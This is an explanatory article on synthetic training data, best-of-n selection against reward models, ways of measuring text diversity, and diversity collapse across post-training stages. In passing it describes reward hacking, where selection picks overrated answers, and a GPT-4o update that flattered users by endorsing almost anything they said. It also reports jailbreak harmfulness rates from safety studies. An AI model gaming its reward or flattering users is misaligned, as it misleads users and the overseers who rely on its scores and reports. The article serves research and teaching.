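# Diversity of synthetic data from language models and best-of-n selection against a reward model

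## How language models generate and select their own training data

Synthetic data is training text written by a language model instead of a person. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it generates an answer one token at a time. Developers first pretrain the model on general text to produce a base model. They then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, a series of shorter stages that includes fine-tuning on examples, preference training and reinforcement learning.

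Synthetic text has largely replaced human writing in fine-tuning examples. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the change to the arrival of GPT-4-class models, which were better than most human writers at producing answers in bulk. Synthetic datasets have grown from roughly 10 million training tokens in Alpaca (2023) to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3 (2025). Synthetic data is also cheaper. By Lambert's estimate, asking a person which of two answers is better costs a dollar or more, while asking a frontier model costs less than a cent. People are still important for the hardest problems and for establishing which answers are right, and the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset.

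The quality of a model's answers varies, so developers often generate several answers to each prompt and keep only the best. In the simplest method, best-of-n selection, they generate n answers, score each one, and keep the one with the highest score. This method depends on the answers differing from one another.

### From one prompt to a training example

Take the prompt "How many minutes are there in two and a half hours?" It passes through five steps.

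1. The current model writes n answers, which form the candidate set.
2. A reward model gives each answer a number. This number is the proxy reward, and it stands in for true quality, which nobody can measure directly at this scale.
3. The developer's software keeps the answer with the highest proxy reward and discards the rest.
4. Fine-tuning adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the kept answer, exactly as if a person had written it.
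5. The new model replaces the old one, and the process starts again.

This loop is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces the general idea of rejection sampling to von Neumann in 1951. The paper explains that people find it easier to pick a good answer from several than to write one, but picking is still manual work, so developers train a model to do it.

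In each round of training in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), the researchers took 2,048 prompts and generated 32 answers to each, 65,536 in all. They kept the highest-scored answer to each prompt, about 3% of the total, fine-tuned the model on those 2,048 answers, and started the next round with the fine-tuned model. Meta's developers used much the same method for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), treating the best-scored answer as the "new gold standard" for its prompt. They sampled answers only from their largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and then trained the smaller models on the answers selected from it.

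Lambert calls the method one of the most widely used and least documented in the field, and notes that there is no standard explanation of why it works so well. Successful versions have sampled 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

### Sampling and temperature

The answers differ because the model draws each token at random. At every position it computes a raw score $z_i$ for each possible next token, and the sampling software turns these scores into probabilities:

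$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. Suppose three tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, they are 87%, 12% and just under 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, and all n answers come out the same. One different token early in an answer changes the context for every later prediction, so small differences in these probabilities can produce quite different texts.

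Lambert puts the usual temperature range for rejection sampling at 0.7 to 1.0. Higher temperatures increase variety, but *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) found that many of its high-temperature samples contained tokens that belong to no natural language.

### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They train it on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with the preferred one marked. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, which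 was correct but also longer and more cautious. The mark doesn't show which of these differences led the user to prefer it.

The Bradley-Terry model connects such marks to scores. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

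When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all pairs. The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the reward model ranks correctly by one point and 1.31 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by one point.

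Liu and colleagues point out that only differences between scores are meaningful in this model, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The constant could even vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit, since both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. The scores are therefore much more reliable for ranking answers to the same prompt than for ranking answers to different prompts.

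### Best-of-n as an algorithm

Best-of-n is one line of mathematics:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,n\}} r(x, y_j), \qquad y_1, \dots, y_n \text{ drawn independently from the model}$$

A developer with many prompts has to decide whether to select the best answers to each prompt or the best across all prompts. Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four answers to each.

| Prompt | Scores of its four answers | Kept: best per prompt | Kept: top five overall |
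|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

The twenty answers have an average score of 0.51. Selection within prompts raises the average to 0.76, and selection across prompts raises it to 0.78. The extra 0.02 comes from dropping prompt 5 and using prompt 3 twice, so the training set covers fewer questions. This gain also depends on comparing scores between prompts, and pairwise training does not ensure that those scores are comparable. Selection within prompts therefore looks like the safer default.

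Lambert's companion code pairs each selected training set with a control set of answers picked at random from the same candidates, because a higher average score does not establish that the selection helped. If the model trained on the selected answers does no better than one trained on the control set, the reward model or the candidates supplied no useful signal.

OpenAI uses "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as synonyms for best-of-n in a post on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Lambert uses "rejection sampling" only for best-of-n followed by fine-tuning.

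### Where the selected answer goes

The selected answer may go straight to a user, which leaves the model unchanged but requires generating n answers to deliver one. OpenAI used best-of-n this way with WebGPT, an early model that answered questions by browsing the web. Choosing the best of 4 answers significantly increased human preference, and the best of 64 beat a version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts. Lambert notes that "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

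Developers may instead add the answer to a fine-tuning set. They then generate the extra samples only once, hoping that the next model will give answers of that standard on the first try. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies extra sampling that helps only the current answer as scaling at inference time, and storing output for later, separate training as "training-time amortization".

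The scorer need not be a model of human preferences. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), a teacher model writes several explanations of why a customer might want an item. A second, frozen model scores each explanation by how much it improves the prediction of the item the customer actually chose. The method fine-tunes on the best explanation only if it improves on the prediction from the customer's history alone. Plain best-of-n has no such threshold, so it keeps a winner even when all the candidates are poor.

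Third, the developer can store the selected answer with a lower-scored one as a preference pair, marking the selected answer as better. These pairs can be used to train a new reward model, or to train the language model directly through methods such as direct preference optimisation, which widens the gap between the probabilities of the better and the worse answer.

### Three things called diversity

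Researchers use "diversity" for at least three properties of synthetic data. The first is the variety of prompts, which is greater in a dataset that covers cooking, tax law and algebra than in one that covers only algebra. The second is the variety of answers to a single prompt. The third is within-prompt spread, the standard deviation of true quality among those answers. A dataset can have a lot of one and almost none of another. For example, a dataset of ten thousand different questions, each with four near-identical answers, has varied prompts but little variety among the candidate answers to each one.

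The difference between variety of wording and spread of quality is easy to see in the question about minutes. Suppose one model gives the answers in set A:

- "150 minutes."
- "It comes to 150."
- "Two hours are 120, plus 30 makes 150."
- "Multiply 2.5 by 60: 150."

Another model generates set B, which contains four answers. Two are "The answer is 150 minutes", and the other two are the same sentence with 130 and 250 in place of 150. A correct answer has a quality of 1, and a wrong answer has a quality of 0.

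| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Different words, as a share of all words | 16 of 19 (0.84) | 7 of 20 (0.35) |
| Different final answers | 1 | 3 |
| Correct answers | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Within-prompt spread | 0 | 0.5 |

Set A varies far more in wording, but selecting among its members cannot improve correctness, whereas in set B correctness depends on which member is selected.

### How researchers measure variety

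The oldest diversity measures count words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (runs of n words) in a group of answers divided by the total number of n-grams; the first row of the table above is distinct-1. Long texts score lower because they repeat common words, so *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) also uses an expectation-adjusted version that corrects for length and vocabulary size. Self-BLEU uses BLEU, a score for the overlap between a machine translation and a reference text, to compare each answer with the others in its group, and then averages the scores. Identical answers get 1 and completely different ones get 0.

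Other measures try to get at meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, and the average distance between the vectors of a group, often one minus their cosine similarity, indicates how far the answers differ in content. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), turns similarities of this kind into an effective number of different items. It takes the matrix of similarities between all n answers, divides it by n, computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and returns

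$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score ranges from 1, when all answers are identical, to n, when they are fully dissimilar in the sense of *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026). If two answers count as identical when they give the same number and as fully dissimilar otherwise, set A scores 1 and set B scores 2.83, slightly less than 3 because one of its three distinct answers occurs twice. A general-purpose sentence encoder would probably score set B close to 1, since its sentences differ only in one number. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) therefore compares systems only under the same encoder.

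When answers end in a definite result, counting the different results measures their diversity. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) does this with diff@k, the average number of different final answers per question. For open-ended writing, *NoveltyBench* (2025) uses a classifier trained on human annotations to sort k answers into groups of equivalents, and the score is the number of groups. Two stories with the same plot but different character names fall into one group.

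None of these numbers characterises a model by itself, because each depends on the task and on which outputs are compared. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams for a base model and for the assistant made from it. The value falls from 1.09 to 0.72 on XSum, a news-summary task, but only from 1.06 to 1.05 on WildBench, a set of user requests. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) applies self-BLEU to a model's outputs for different inputs, whereas *Intent Factored Generation* applies it to several answers to the same input. Only the second use is relevant to best-of-n, which selects among answers to the same input.

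All of these measure how texts or results differ. Measuring within-prompt spread requires a separate judgement of how good each answer is, from an answer key, a test program or a stronger "gold" reward model.

### Reward hacking and overfitting

Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, happens when selection or training raises the proxy reward while true quality stalls or falls. Every proxy reward contains some reward-model error, a part that does not reflect true quality, so searching for high scores finds overrated answers as well as good ones.

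Overoptimisation differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on them and badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains that an overoptimised model earns higher scores from the reward model, even on new prompts, but those higher scores no longer mean it is closer to the real goal. Typical results are long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, or rare tokens that the model repeats because they happen to raise the score.

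Testing on held-out prompts exposes overfitting, but not reward hacking if the same reward model scores the answers. Best-of-n can also overoptimise without fine-tuning the language model, by picking answers that the reward model overrates.

The usual metrics can look good even when a model's behavior has gone wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that led the model to endorse almost anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training that the reward included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, that offline benchmarks looked good, and that users in trial comparisons preferred the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but no deployment test measured flattery.

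Best-of-n selection picks whichever of a model's n candidates scores highest on a proxy reward, so it also favors candidates that the proxy overrates. How does the variety of those candidates affect which one is chosen, and the next model trained on it?

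## How diverse synthetic data affects the model trained on it

Training on ten thousand near-identical answers takes as much computing time as training on ten thousand varied ones, but the model learns less and its output becomes less varied.

### Why near-identical examples teach less

Training lowers the loss $-\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next in the example, token $k$. The slope of this loss with respect to the model's raw scores is

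$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_k)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_k)}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq k)$$

A training step therefore raises the score of token $k$ in proportion to $1-p_k$ and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability.

Suppose again that three tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The first training example containing the top token pushes its score up with a strength of 0.33. Once copies of that example have raised the score from 2 to 4, the token's probability is 94% and the strength of the push has fallen to 0.06. The first copy carried about 0.6 bits of information, and the latest carries 0.1. The combined probability of the other two tokens has dropped from 33% to 6%. Real networks share parameters between examples, so examples that are similar but not identical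 have much the same effect on one another.

The loss over a dataset is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose a model solves a type of problem with algebra 60% of the time and with a table 40% of the time. If 95 of the 100 solutions selected for training use algebra, training moves the model towards using algebra 95% of the time, even if the solutions with tables were just as correct.

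### Quality, diversity and complexity

A diverse dataset can still be a bad one. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three properties that researchers often conflate. Quality is how correct the examples are, or how well they fit a target task. Diversity is how much of the task they cover and how much they differ from each other. Complexity is how difficult they are, or how many steps and ideas they combine.

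Measuring a maths dataset's quality by its share of correct final answers ignores the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps still counts as correct.

Havrilla and colleagues conclude from the studies they reviewed that data quality mostly improves performance on tasks like those in the training data, while diversity mostly improves performance on unfamiliar ones. A suitable level of complexity helps with both. These are generalisations across experiments that measured quality, diversity and complexity in different ways, so they are a guide to what to expect and may not hold in every case.

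Filtering synthetic data for quality can make it less difficult and less diverse. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and solves 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Keeping only the correct solutions raises the share that are correct from 55% to 100%, but hard problems fall from half of the dataset to 20 out of 110, or 18%. Any topic that appears only among the hard problems may disappear. Sampling more solutions to the hard problems would recover much of what is lost. With eight independent attempts at each, about 83 of the 100 would have at least one correct solution.

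Quality and diversity also conflict in the model that generates the data. Havrilla and colleagues observe that developers optimise and evaluate many models for output quality alone, which limits the variety of the data those models can produce. They think it is still an open question how complexity trades off against quality and diversity.

### Maths problems with controlled variety

An experiment that isolates the effect of diversity has to vary it while keeping quality, quantity and source fixed. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*. They took a small share of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, as seeds. GPT-4.1 rewrote each seed many times, and later OpenAI models wrote the solutions. Each seed got 999 rewrites when 0.1% of the problems were seeds and nine when 10% were, so the total size stayed the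 same.

The researchers compared each dataset with a reference set containing one rewrite of every GSM8K problem. They converted all the texts to vectors and calculated two scores. Fidelity depends on $N$, the average distance from a synthetic text to its nearest neighbour in the reference set. Diversity depends on how much further the texts would have to move to cover the whole reference set evenly:

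$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-N/\kappa}, \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(W-N)/\kappa}$$

Here $W$ is the smallest average distance of any matching that covers every reference text, and $\kappa$ is the average distance between two random draws from the reference set. Suppose the reference set has two texts 10 units apart, and both synthetic texts are identical to the first. $N$ is 0, so fidelity is 1. To cover both reference texts, one synthetic text must be matched to the second, 10 units away, so $W$ is 5. Two random draws are the same text half the time and 10 units apart otherwise, so $\kappa$ is also 5, and diversity is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

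Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on each of seven datasets. Accuracy on GSM8K's test problems had a correlation of 0.973 with diversity and no statistically significant correlation with fidelity. The model trained on the reference set scored higher than one trained on the original problems, so poor rewriting is unlikely to explain the low scores of models trained on the narrow datasets.

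There are only seven datasets, and those with more seeds also draw on more human-written problems, but this is still the cleanest evidence that variety itself matters. It concerns variety among prompts, not among several answers to one prompt.

### Diversity in pretraining

Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) had already studied the question in pretraining in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, which they describe as the first large-scale study of its kind. Word counts and standard clustering barely distinguished their datasets, so they built a measure that uses a language model as the judge. The model first derives grouping criteria, such as subject or density of concepts, from small samples of the data. It then sorts ten random texts at a time into clusters and is prompted again to check the result. Each batch's score is the number of clusters divided by the number of texts per cluster,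 and the final measure is the average over 5,000 batches. Ten texts score 2.5 (5/2) if they form five pairs and 0.4 (2/5) if they form two groups of five.

The researchers extracted 620,000 topics from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write passages about them. They mixed these passages with 34 billion tokens of real web text, code and mathematics, and pretrained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They tested each model on eight benchmarks of common sense and language understanding, then fine-tuned it on the same instruction data and tested it again.

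The most informative comparison used increasingly detailed prompts with the same generator and pool of topics. The simplest prompt gave only a topic and keywords. Others added a style, such as a blog post or an academic textbook, and then a persona for the intended reader. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Synthetic text added | 350M, pretrained | 350M, fine-tuned | 1.4B, pretrained | 1.4B, fine-tuned |
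|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.94 | 50.00 | 54.76 | 57.16 |
| Topic | 51.40 | 53.03 | 56.15 | 59.88 |
| Topic and style | 51.81 | 53.37 | 56.74 | 60.97 |
| Topic, style and persona | 51.92 | 54.29 | 57.82 | 61.32 |
| Several topics, style and persona | 51.74 | 54.06 | 56.99 | 60.59 |

Styles and personas together added 0.52 points to the small model before fine-tuning and 1.26 after. The larger model gained 1.67 points before and 1.44 after, which does not fit Chen and colleagues' conclusion that diversity in pretraining data matters more after fine-tuning than before. Offering GPT-4o several topics at once lowered both the cluster score and accuracy, perhaps because the model kept combining the topics in similar ways. A prompt that names a reader may also produce clearer writing, so even this comparison does not fully separate diversity from quality.

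The researchers also varied the number of topics (100,000 or 300,000) and the number of passages per topic (10, 20 or 30). The 1.4B model did best with 300,000 topics and 20 passages each, scoring 55.81% before fine-tuning. Increasing the passages to 30 per topic lowered this to 55.24% and also lowered the cluster score.

The comparison between 100,000 and 300,000 topics is harder to interpret because the narrower data was also more repetitive. The datasets ranged from 0.58 to 4.43 billion tokens, and Chen and colleagues weighted each up to 4.5 billion, so the smallest counted almost eight times and the largest about once. Some of the small model's results also look doubtful. With 300,000 topics, its pretrained scores for 10 and 20 passages are identical to two decimal places on five of the eight benchmarks and differ by exactly 1, 1 and 3 points on the other three, which looks like a copying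 error.

### Repetition, share and source quality

Reusing one synthetic dataset eventually harms the model. Chen and colleagues weighted 12.9 billion synthetic tokens in the training mixture as if there were between 1 and 50 billion of them. The 350M model's accuracy generally rose up to 20 billion and dropped sharply beyond 34 billion. At 50 billion, each synthetic token counted almost four times, and synthetic text made up about 60% of the mixture.

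That share is not necessarily a problem. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90% while keeping the total at 21 billion tokens. Benchmark scores were highest at 60% to 80%, peaking at 16.8, compared with 13.8 for ordinary web text. The two experiments used different data and tests, but they suggest that repetition caused the drop in the earlier one.

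The measured effect of synthetic data also depends on the test. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) reports that, in language-model experiments on Wikipedia text, training with a fixed synthetic share of 30%, 60% or 90% gave consistently worse validation loss than training on real text alone. Validation loss measures how well a model predicts more text of the same kind, so it can worsen while scores on question-answering benchmarks improve. Low-quality synthetic text did harm even when the model trained on real text afterwards. The experiments varied the quality and share of synthetic text but not its diversity.

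Comparisons between generators confound diversity with quality. In the study by Chen and colleagues, passages from GPT-4o were more diverse than those from GPT-3.5 and produced better models, but GPT-4o probably also makes fewer mistakes. Mixing the output of four generators improved on GPT-4o alone by only 0.11 points before fine-tuning and 0.17 after. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), by contrast, the choice of generator made little difference. Models from four families rephrased web text with the same prompt, and their data improved accuracy over the baseline by 3.4 to 4.4 points. A generator's benchmark score did not predict how useful its data would be. A rephrasing model takes its facts from the source text, which may be why its own knowledge mattered less.

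### One source model or several

An early study, *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023), found that training successive models only on synthetic text made their output less and less diverse. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on human writing and used it to generate a synthetic dataset of the same size. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on that dataset and repeated the process until they had six models in sequence. They did this separately for news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. Diversity fell most in the tasks that called for the most creativity.

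That design used no real text after the first round, only one source model and no selection step, and these choices affect how narrowing develops over repeated rounds. Later experiments changed the first two conditions. The pretraining studies showed that synthetic text can help when developers mix it with real text, and *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) tested whether using several source models could reduce the narrowing.

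The researchers replaced the human-written answers in Dolly, a set of about 15,000 questions, with synthetic ones. A single Llama model generated all the answers in one version, and four models of similar size generated those in the other. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters for one round on each version and, for comparison, on the human answers.

The main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Before fine-tuning, the 8B model had a perplexity of 8.33 on human answers it had not seen. Training on answers from one small model raised this to 11.04, whereas training on answers from four small models lowered it to 6.88. Training on human answers lowered it to 4.34. Answers from several models were therefore a better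 substitute for human text than answers from a single model, but still a poor substitute.

The effects on variety were smaller. On a self-BLEU scale where 100 is most varied, wording within the 8B model's responses scored 75.1 before fine-tuning, 73.1 after training on one source and 75.5 after training on four. Across its responses to different questions, the single-source version scored slightly higher than the four-source version (53.7 against 53.0), although for the 70B model four sources always scored higher. Variety of meaning did not change significantly. None of these tests compared several answers to the same question, so they don't show whether training on several sources would give best-of-n more varied candidates.

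Schaffelder and Gatt also tested safety with 1,120 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a model's refusals. The table gives the share of responses that an automated judge rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

| Source of the fine-tuning answers | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 38.0% | 14.1% |
| One small model | 66.3% | 64.1% |
| Four small models | 59.4% | 39.6% |
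| One medium model | not tested | 21.9% |
| Four medium models | not tested | 28.8% |
| One large model | not tested | 30.1% |
| Four large models | not tested | 50.8% |
| People | 54.5% | 48.4% |

Models trained on data from four sources were safer than those trained on data from one when the source models were small, but more dangerous when the source models were medium or large. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models have different rules about what to refuse, and that mixing their answers sends conflicting signals, but they did not test this explanation. The judge was also the untuned version of the 70B model.

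The comparison does not isolate diversity, as the researchers acknowledge. Adding sources also mixes different styles, abilities and kinds of safety training. For the 8B model, the single source was the model itself, so going from one source to four also meant learning partly from other models instead of only from its own answers.

### Variety in safety training

*TRIDENT* (2025) tested this more directly by deliberately varying the data used for safety training. Its harmful requests differ in wording, malicious intent and jailbreak tactic. To test the effect of wording, the researchers made versions of the dataset with less lexical variety and kept the other two as constant as possible. Models trained on the more varied wording were safer across several sets of attacks. Differences in wording that wouldn't help best-of-n on a maths question can therefore be valuable in safety training, because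 people may phrase the same harmful request in many ways.

Using answers from more than one model can make preference training less effective. *More is Less* (2025) compared two kinds of preference pair for safety training. One kind paired an answer from GPT-4o with an answer from the model being trained, while the other used only that model's own answers, ranked by a reward model. The pairs with GPT-4o produced less safe models, even though the training appeared to succeed. Answers from two models are easy to tell apart by superficial features, so the trained model can learn those features instead of what makes an answer safe. The result is therefore not evidence that diversity itself is harmful.

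In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that training on a narrow set of prompts very similar to a test for blackmail greatly reduced blackmail on that test but did not improve results on a separate alignment assessment. In a more technical account, Anthropic reports consistent gains from diversifying the training data in simple ways, such as adding definitions of tools that the model never needed to use. It also reports gains from improving the responses themselves, but does not say how much of the improvement came from diversity and how much from quality.

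## Why a model's answers to one prompt resemble each other

A base model usually gives more varied answers to a prompt than the assistant trained from it. Researchers call a large drop in variety "diversity collapse", and it leaves best-of-n selection with fewer distinct answers to choose from.

### How post-training concentrates probability

Each stage of post-training can narrow the range of answers a model gives. Fine-tuning on answers from one or two other models teaches the model their habits. Preference training makes a style less probable if it appears mostly among the rejected answers, even where that style would be acceptable. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of answers that score well.

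Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of one have moved from those of the other, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The solution is

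$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge would prefer the higher-scoring answer 52% of the time. But with $\beta$ at 0.05, the solution makes that answer $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, a split of 88% to 12%. A lead of one full point would make it almost half a billion times as likely. Real training stops well short of this solution but moves toward it, whether the lead reflects true quality or reward-model error.

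### An early measurement of the stages

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared fine-tuning, best-of-16 and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons, and then applied reinforcement learning with $\beta$ set to 0.05. To measure variety, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

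The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the fine-tuned model's, in wording (expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams) and in meaning (embedding distance). The two models did not differ meaningfully on a third measure, which uses a classifier to check whether texts contradict or imply one another.

Across different posts, the gap between the two models was much smaller. Best-of-16 selection from the fine-tuned model kept variety in wording and meaning across posts about the same or raised it slightly, so using a reward model does not by itself explain why the RLHF model lost variety across posts. GPT-4, as judge, also rated the best-of-16 summaries above the RLHF model's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model may be the better choice for rejection sampling.

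The diversity comparison starts from the fine-tuned model, so it does not measure how much variety fine-tuning had already removed. The researchers also found no meaningful differences in early tests on general instructions, perhaps because their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

When Kirk and colleagues increased $\beta$, the summaries became both worse and less varied, although the formula implies that a larger $\beta$ should keep the model closer to its more varied starting point. The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and evidently does not predict the result of a real training run.

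### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* starts from the base model and follows it through every stage. The researchers used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. They compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters, which belong to three lineages:

- **Think** learns to reason at length before answering. Its fine-tuning data consists of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
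- **Instruct** answers directly. Its fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think model and uses about 2.2 million examples from a broader mix of sources, including several GPT models.
- **RL-Zero** applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The researchers gave each version prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed the reasoning traces, leaving only the final answers. They used the same three kinds of measure as Kirk and colleagues, plus the Vendi score. The table shows average changes in embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's value.

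| Lineage | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think loses most of its variety in fine-tuning, so preference training has little left to remove. Instruct's net change of −38 points is Think's fall of 62 followed by a recovery of 24, so further training on broader data brought some variety back. The researchers attribute the difference to the number and range of sources. That is plausible, but the Instruct data also drops the reasoning traces and adds new kinds of task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

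RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, as would be expected when training achieves little and hardly changes the model. The base model solves 56% of the GSM8K maths problems at the first attempt, the RL-Zero versions solve 50% to 61%, and Think solves 93%. Reinforcement learning can narrow answers sharply in other circumstances. On GSM8K, it reduced Instruct's diversity by 37% of the base model's level, the largest loss at any stage other than fine-tuning.

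The outputs lost much more variety in meaning than in wording. On a story-writing task, Think's distinct n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. As measured by the Vendi score, the 16 stories were equivalent to 2.6 different ones, down from 6.9. A judge model preferred Think's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

### Questions of values

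PRISM, the dataset that includes the question about South Africa's president, also covers topics on which people legitimately disagree. Embedding distance on PRISM fell by 78% in both Think and Instruct. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it fell by 79% in Think and 67% in Instruct.

The researchers describe these as Think's steepest losses and attribute them to its two teachers, which could not represent the full range of perspectives. The pattern is less clear in their figures, where Think's diversity fell by 80% on XSum's news summaries and by only 48% on WildBench, which they also class as a test of value pluralism. The loss on PRISM matters more for its consequences than for its size, because sixteen similar answers to a moral question may leave out positions that many people hold, while sixteen similar summaries of a news story do little harm.

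Embedding distance cannot show which positions have disappeared. A score above 1 on the contradiction measure means that answers contradict each other more than they agree. On PRISM, Think scored 1.04 and Instruct scored 0.95. Think's answers still conflicted somewhat, but the researchers could not tell whether the conflict reflected a range of views or inconsistency.

### Testing whether the reasoning format is responsible

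To test whether Think gives similar answers because it always reasons first, the researchers made it skip its reasoning and answer directly. They report that this recovered no diversity, and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights, not in the format.

That holds for most of the tasks. On GSM8K, for example, embedding distance barely moved, from 0.051 to 0.052. But the detailed results show a large rise on all three summarisation tasks, from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, from 0.091 to 0.220 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and from 0.092 to 0.167 on XSum. Quality fell at the same time. The share of Reddit summaries that a judge preferred to the reference summary dropped from 38% to 13%, so some of the added variety probably came from bad summaries.

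### How much of the loss is the removal of errors

A model's answers become less varied as it makes fewer mistakes, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right. To separate this effect from other losses of diversity, the researchers measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If diversity falls just as much among the correct answers, the drop is not just a result of fewer mistakes.

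The table applies this to three of the tasks, using the embedding distances for the base model and the final Instruct model. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, and IFEval tests whether answers follow formatting instructions.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share of the fall that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
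| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

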